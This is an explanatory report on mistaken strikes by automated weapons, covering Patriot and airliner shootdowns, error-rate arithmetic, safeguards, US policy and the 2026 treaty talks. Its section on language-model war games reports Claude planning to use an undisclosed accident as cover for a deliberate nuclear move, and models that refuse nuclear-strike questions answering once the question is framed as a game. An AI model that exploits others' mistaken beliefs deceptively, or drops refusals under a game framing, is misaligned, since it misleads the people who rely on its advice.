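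The researchers told teams, at random, that the system assessed threats correctly either 70 to 85 percent of the time or 95 to 99 percent of the time. Neither the stated accuracy nor the crew's level of training had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. With about 24 teams in each group, however, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 40 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. If stated accuracy really had no effect, that would be alarming, because the less accurate system could misjudge nearly one threat in three.

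In the second round, a destroyer connected to the system fired on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. The researchers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended. Some teams then learned that China was moving to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and others that China had condemned the attack but withdrawn its boats and called for calm. China's response did change the teams' advice.

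The players advised the side that had fired, and the researchers scripted China's reaction, so the game can't show whether a victim would retaliate. It does suggest that what happens after an accident depends partly on how the victim responds, because the side at fault adjusts its plans accordingly. If the victim shows restraint, the other side may find it easier to apologise instead of preparing for a fight.

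Lamparth and colleagues also report that teams that chose aggressive actions in the first round did so again in the second 94 percent of the time, against 65 percent for teams that had chosen de-escalation. The researchers counted deterring China, gathering intelligence and raising weapons production as aggressive, along with invasion, so a team could be classed as aggressive without choosing to attack.

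A survey could test the victim's side more directly by describing the same lost airliner to everyone and varying only the explanation: a deliberate order, an officer's mistake or a software fault. If people wanted less retaliation for the software fault than for the officer's mistake, automation would have a calming effect that is missing from premise 3. If they blamed a government more for letting a machine decide, automation would increase the desire to retaliate.

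Published surveys seem mostly to have tested related questions. Lin-Greenberg asked officers about lost drones. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, studied nuclear threats backed by automated systems. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes their result as showing that such threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. Reduced human control might also make it easier to believe that an automated weapon fired by accident, but evidence that people believe a threat doesn't show that they would forgive an attack.

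### War games played by language models

Researchers have had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play national leaders in simulated crises. The best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Each model played all eight countries in a 14-day simulation. All five tended to escalate suddenly, and the escalation sometimes included nuclear attacks. These models are now several generations old.

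Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a version of this game to see whether simple changes would calm the players. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and scored each country's moves on a scale that runs from −2 for peace moves to 60 for a nuclear attack:

| Change to the game | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
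| A short summary of escalation theory | About 5.9 | 8 percent |
| An instruction to weigh aims against unwanted responses | 4.61 | 28 percent |
| Less randomness in the model's answers | 3.96 | 38 percent |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 | 48 percent |
| An instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57 percent |

The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They showed that a user can change a model's advice by adding fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. But they ran each version only ten times, always from a calm starting point, and the countries still became more aggressive as the days passed. The score also doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that surrendered to every demand would get an excellent score.

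Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan game to three language models as well as the human experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the humans on only 10 and 9 actions, respectively. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. Such models are poor substitutes for human players for learning how a cabinet would react.

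Payne's games are the most relevant to mistaken attacks because they included accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 moves, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of changing into a move up to three steps more extreme. The side whose move had changed knew it was an accident, but its opponent saw only the more extreme move.

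Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. Small risks add up in a long crisis. If each nuclear-level move has a 10 percent chance of an accident, a game with 13 such moves has a 75 percent chance of at least one.

Some models tried to exploit their accidents instead of showing contrition. In one game, Claude reasoned that its opponent did not know about the accident, so Claude could use it as cover for a deliberate nuclear move. GPT-5.2 thought its accident might make the enemy believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. According to Payne's main text, accidents also turned two of GPT-5.2's moves, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, into all-out nuclear war. Several of his footnotes describe the same moves as deliberate, so the details are uncertain.

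The games were generally violent. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level moves. The rules encouraged this, because the side that chose the more extreme move usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. GPT-5.2 also escalated further under deadlines, with its typical peak on the 1,000-point scale rising from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. Since Elbaum and Panter's instructions lowered escalation and Payne's deadlines seem to have raised it, a model that gives cautious advice in one test may not do so in a real crisis with an ultimatum.

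*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but that all nine models took part when the decision was described as a move in a board game. Results from such games show how a model plays when it has been told that nothing real is at stake.

The models in these studies gave strategic advice in text and controlled no weapon. The software in a Patriot battery, by contrast, compares a track with stored criteria and does not reason about credibility or reputation. The games therefore provide no evidence about how often an automated weapon misidentifies an aircraft or how quickly it fires. They become relevant later, if a government that has lost an airliner asks a language model what to do next. The advice would probably still depend heavily on the wording of the question and on which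 model answers it, but the rates of nuclear use in the games almost certainly would not carry over.

### Which premises the evidence reaches

Of the two premises, only Premise 3 has direct evidence from real crises. Victims often suspect a deliberate attack, as Iran did in 1988 and Poland in 2025, but open military retaliation has been rare. The sinking of the Maine is the strongest candidate for an exception, and in the Gulf of Tonkin the retaliation came from the side that had made the mistake. This evidence does not show how a strong country would respond if an automated weapon killed hundreds of its citizens in peacetime.

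For premise 4, the evidence that automation speeds up an exchange comes from simulation, mainly a single RAND war game. No real case or controlled experiment supports the claim that automation makes the exchange larger than people would have made it.

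## Limits on the damage one error can do

Even a very accurate weapon will sometimes fire at something harmless, so its owner needs ways to prevent a mistaken shot, interrupt it or make amends afterwards. Most of these methods are simple, but nearly all reduce protection against real attackers, and armed forces have published few tests of them.

### Before the weapon fires

An owner can restrict where and when the weapon may fire, which reduces the number of harmless objects it examines:

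expected false alarms = harmless objects examined × false-alarm rate

In the example of a thousand tracks, the coastal battery examined 990 harmless aircraft and raised 19.8 false alarms. If it ran for only a tenth of the time, it would raise about 2. But it would also miss nine tenths of the attackers unless its owner knew when to expect them.

CAPTOR, an American mine that released a torpedo at submarines, was tightly restricted in where it was used and what it attacked. Work considers its risk of hitting the wrong target extremely low, because there were no civilian objects in the deep water where it lay, it ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines would have known where the minefields were. Work bases this judgment on the design, not on a measured error rate. CNA recommends introducing autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to recognize, including in air defence.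 The two airliner shootdowns show that air defence near a civil airport does not meet this condition unless the government closes the airspace and accepts the disruption to airlines and passengers.

Restricting a weapon to an area does not protect the people inside it. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then selected a specific target there, apparently propane tanks. Much of this account comes from Ukrainian commanders and from experts who examined the wreckage. If the account is right, the software stayed within the area it was given, and the people who chose that area caused most of the harm.

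Narrowing the list of target types would have helped the British Tornado, since Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world. But a battery that recognizes only the missiles Iraq is known to own will let through one it bought in secret. One compromise is to keep the broad criteria but require a person's approval before firing on any object that doesn't also match a missile Iraq is known to own.

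A second sensor reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first one's. One cheap option for avoiding strikes on airliners is a receiver for the identity and position signals they broadcast. An enemy can fake these signals, so a battery that always held fire when it received one would be easy to fool, but a signal is still a good reason to check the target again.

Repairing IFF sets reduces the number of friendly military aircraft that fail to answer a challenge, though it does not help airliners. It also makes any track that stays silent more likely to be hostile. Suppose that all 990 harmless tracks are friendly military aircraft and that none of the ten attackers answers. If a tenth of the friendly aircraft have faulty sets, 99 of them are silent, and a silent track has about a 9 percent chance of being hostile. If repairs cut the faults to 1 percent, only about 10 friendly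 aircraft are silent, and the chance rises to about 50 percent. If a battery is set to fire when the chance that a track is hostile reaches 10 percent, silence alone would not make it fire before the repairs but would afterwards. Its owner should therefore review the threshold whenever the equipment improves.

Finally, the owner has to decide what the weapon does when data are missing. A safe default would label a track "unknown" when the battery's own IFF or data link fails, warn the crew about the fault and leave the decision to a person. On the Gettysburg, the people on watch did not know that their IFF had failed. With this default, however, an enemy who can jam the link can also stop automatic fire. This is a serious problem for attack drones in Ukraine, which carry targeting software precisely because of jamming. It is less serious for a battery with a crew, which can keep firing manually.

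### When a ten-second delay is affordable

Suppose the coastal battery must spend ten seconds confirming a target's identity before it fires, and an unknown object is approaching from ten kilometres away. An object moving at an airliner's speed of 250 metres a second would still be 7.5 kilometres away when the ten seconds end, while one moving at a missile's speed of 1,000 metres a second would just be arriving.

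The battery's own missile also needs time to fly. Suppose that it averages 1,000 metres a second and has to meet the object at least two kilometres away. It then needs two seconds to get there, during which the object covers another half a kilometre at airliner speed or two kilometres at missile speed. The battery must therefore launch before the object comes within 2.5 or 4 kilometres, and

longest affordable delay = (distance now − last safe launch distance) / speed of the object

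| | Airliner speed | Missile speed |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 10 km | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Distance left after a ten-second delay | 7.5 km | 0 km |
| Last safe launch distance | 2.5 km | 4 km |
| Longest affordable delay | 30 seconds | 6 seconds |

The battery can wait ten seconds when a target approaches at airliner speed, but at missile speed it can wait that long only if it detects the missile at least 14 kilometres away. If the launcher takes five seconds to react, the longest possible delay is five seconds shorter in both cases.

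If the object is flying at airliner speed, the crew has time for a second check. After the delay, the battery's missile meets the object six kilometres out. If it misses, the crew can look for another ten seconds and still fire again while the object is 3.5 kilometres away. If the object is flying at missile speed, a missile fired immediately meets it five kilometres out. That leaves one second to decide on another shot, so it makes sense to fire a salvo rather than pause.

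Even when there is time for a delay, its value depends on how many mistakes it catches. Take 100 approaching tracks, each with a 15 percent chance of being hostile, so that about 85 are harmless. If waiting ten more seconds reveals the truth about 30 percent of the harmless ones, the delay spares about 26 aircraft. If a missed threat is nine times as bad as a mistaken shot, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lets fewer than three more attackers through. At airliner speed, the delay doesn't reduce the number of shots, because a battery that checks for ten seconds between shots has time for two with or without it. At missile speed, the delay leaves no chance of stopping any of the 15 attackers.

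The 30 percent figure is invented, and it would be zero if nobody used the time to look for signs that the object was harmless. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had time to wait that long but did not know that waiting might help.

The delay rule should depend on the object's measured speed and distance rather than on its label. A delay only for tracks labelled "aircraft" would not have applied in either of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, because the computer had labelled the jets as missiles. A rule based on speed would also delay shots at cruise missiles, since many fly about as fast as an airliner. The battery has time for that delay if the missile is ten kilometres away. If the missile comes over a hill four kilometres away, the delay is limited to six seconds and the battery has to fire without the full check.

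### Caps, pauses and aborts

A cap on shots per track limits how much fire one misidentified aircraft can attract. But if the system creates duplicate tracks for that aircraft, each track has its own allowance, so the total can exceed the cap. A cap on shots into one small volume of sky would limit the total, but it would also protect attackers that fly close together.

An hourly cap on shots addresses Scharre's extreme case of a weapon that keeps attacking wrong targets until its magazine is empty. A battery that fires one of its 20 missiles every ten seconds runs out in just over three minutes. If its crew takes 15 minutes to notice the error, a cap of four shots an hour saves 16 missiles and perhaps several aircraft. But the same cap would have let through at least 16 of the 20 or so ballistic missiles that Iran fired at the base in Jordan in September 2026. A workable version would let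 the crew lift the cap once they have confirmed a raid. The cap would then apply mainly on quiet days, when the base rate is low and most alarms are false. No armed force appears to have published a trial of such a cap.

A forced pause after the first engagement could prevent further shots until someone has rechecked what the weapon hit. On the Gettysburg, a pause might have spared the crew of the second jet a near miss if the people on watch had used it to recheck their target. But when several attackers come as a group, a pause also helps the second one.

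Pausing one battery does not stop others with the same software fault from repeating the error. Patriot units shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 more than a week apart. The US Army could have suspended automatic fire on every battery after the first accident, but Iraq was still launching ballistic missiles. Suspending it only for anti-radiation missiles, the class the Tornado was mistaken for, would have weakened the defense less, but it would not have saved the F/A-18, which the computer misclassified as a ballistic missile.

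The last chance to prevent a mistaken strike is to abort the missile in flight. In the delay example, the missile reaches an object flying at airliner speed six seconds after launch, which is hardly enough time to notice a mistake and act on it. At 50 kilometres it takes 40 seconds, so an abort link is much more useful on a long-range weapon. Work notes that such a link could have solved the problem with LOCAAS, the search weapon that the Pentagon never fielded, but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. According to Just Security, people did most of the flying on earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American attack drone, and had to give up control only for the final dive.

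### After a mistaken shot

Recorded data let investigators find out what went wrong, and they let a government show that it did not mean to attack. The Aegis data from the Vincennes showed that the crew had been wrong to believe the airliner was descending, whereas the full report on the F/A-18 is still classified and outsiders are still guessing what went wrong. The record should include the track, the IFF challenges and replies, the software's scores, the firing threshold in force and the time of each human action. Storing this data is cheap. The main risk is that an enemy could learn the threshold and try to stay below it. A government could reduce that risk by showing the records to a neutral investigator instead of publishing them.

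A quick admission helps because the victim may decide within hours how to respond. Azerbaijan's anger at Russia over its lost airliner was mainly about the concealment, which is the best evidence that delay does harm of its own. But a hasty statement can be wrong. In 1988 the United States first announced that it had shot down a fighter, when it had in fact shot down an airliner. The safest early statement is short, confirming only that the battery fired, that it has stopped, and that an investigation has begun.

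Military hotlines let a government tell the other side that an attack was a mistake before the facts are public. They cost little, but they help only if governments use them. India and Pakistan have had a line between their senior operations officers for decades, but India reportedly did not use it when one of its missiles went astray. A denial alone proves nothing, so the call is more useful if it includes details the other side can check, such as the position of the battery involved and the time its radar will go silent.

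Compensation comes too late to affect the first decision to retaliate. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for Flight 655 almost eight years after the shootdown, or about $213,000 for each person killed. That total would buy about 16 of the newest Patriot interceptors at 2026 prices, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to compensation. Governments may be more reluctant to accept legal blame, which the United States avoided in that settlement. An early offer might ease the grievance, but the Flight 655 payment, the best-known example, came too late to show whether an offer would prevent retaliation.

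### What American rules require

The United States has the most detailed public policy on autonomous weapons. Its current version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Several of its provisions bear on mistaken or excessive fire:

- A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. Otherwise it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".
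- Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after software changes.
- The armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests.
- Before fielding certain weapons, senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram them quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive sets no maximum error rate, cap on shots or minimum pause. It tells officials to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but gives no figures. It also states that minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This is the same tradeoff as in the firing threshold, and the directive leaves it to commanders and officials.

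US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. The definition covers an attack on an airliner that a computer selects by itself. It applies less clearly when a crew deliberately fires at a track it has misidentified. It would not cover surplus missiles fired at a real attacker over an empty sea.

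Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in urgent cases. Weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or very large attacks are exempt if a person supervises them and they fire only at equipment. The tests and design rules still apply. A new system like Patriot would probably be exempt from this highest level of review, even though its type of weapon has the best-documented mistaken shots. The argument for the exemption is that these weapons protect people who have only seconds to react, and that armed forces have decades of experience with them.

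Another gap concerns weapons that the directive calls semi-autonomous. These may attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against a formation that scatters before they arrive. Nobody has settled whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks to attack. If they may, the operator's selection does much less to protect a tractor that a drone mistakes for a tank.

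The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. No revised text appears to be public as of early December. The new version could be stricter or looser, since the memorandum calls both for reliable, controllable AI systems and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

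Other documents from 2026 favour speed. According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and it suggests that future wars may require fully autonomous ones. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any. On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

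Waiting for a perfect review can lead to deaths, as when an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. The definition of a material change also matters. Patriot's software may not have changed much between its tests and its use over Kuwait in 2003, but the air traffic and the likely threats had. If reviewers treat a new theatre of war as the same use, they could miss an error like Patriot's.

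A general law on weapons purchases also requires operational testing before a major system enters full production. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. These notices and reports cover policy and deployments, so Congress could receive all of them on time and still not learn how often a weapon had fired at the wrong object.

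### The treaty talks of 2026

Governments are discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule. In September 2026 governments agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Outlook India. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the convention's expert group had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it would be legally binding.

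The members then met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November. They gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, so the conference created no new limit on any weapon, and existing law continues to apply.

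About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The ICRC says 163 states supported a resolution at the UN General Assembly in October. The two numbers are compatible because the assembly has more members than the convention, and a call to negotiate "an instrument" does not commit a state to a binding one. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, although it is at war and depends heavily on drones.

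Supporters of binding rules argue that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, when or where. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The UN human rights office also fears that autonomous weapons that target people will reach criminals and armed groups. National policies do not address these concerns well, because a government can rewrite or waive its own directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called even the current US directive an inadequate response.

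States that consider existing law sufficient point out that attackers must already distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and avoid excessive harm, whatever weapon they use. Some also see humanitarian benefits in autonomy. Work, for example, expects better software to reduce misidentification, in which case a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Neither side has the comparative error rates that would help to settle the disagreement.

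CNA cites an early study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars but were never at fault. The cars obeyed the traffic rules but failed to anticipate other drivers. A weapon could likewise comply with the law and still hit the wrong objects too often. CNA therefore wants the talks to focus on reducing mistaken attacks rather than on requiring a person to approve each shot.

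The details of a treaty would matter more for misidentification than its legal form. A ban on weapons that target people would not have prevented either Patriot shootdown. Binding limits on target types, areas and duration might help. American policy already requires something close to the area and duration limits. But inspectors would find such limits hard to check, because a software update could quickly remove them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference expects the next two years to help determine which weapons states should ban and which they should regulate.

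Because of the consensus rule, some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider negotiating elsewhere, according to InfoCom, a Greek news site. States negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines this way, after talks under the same convention produced only partial limits. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined it.
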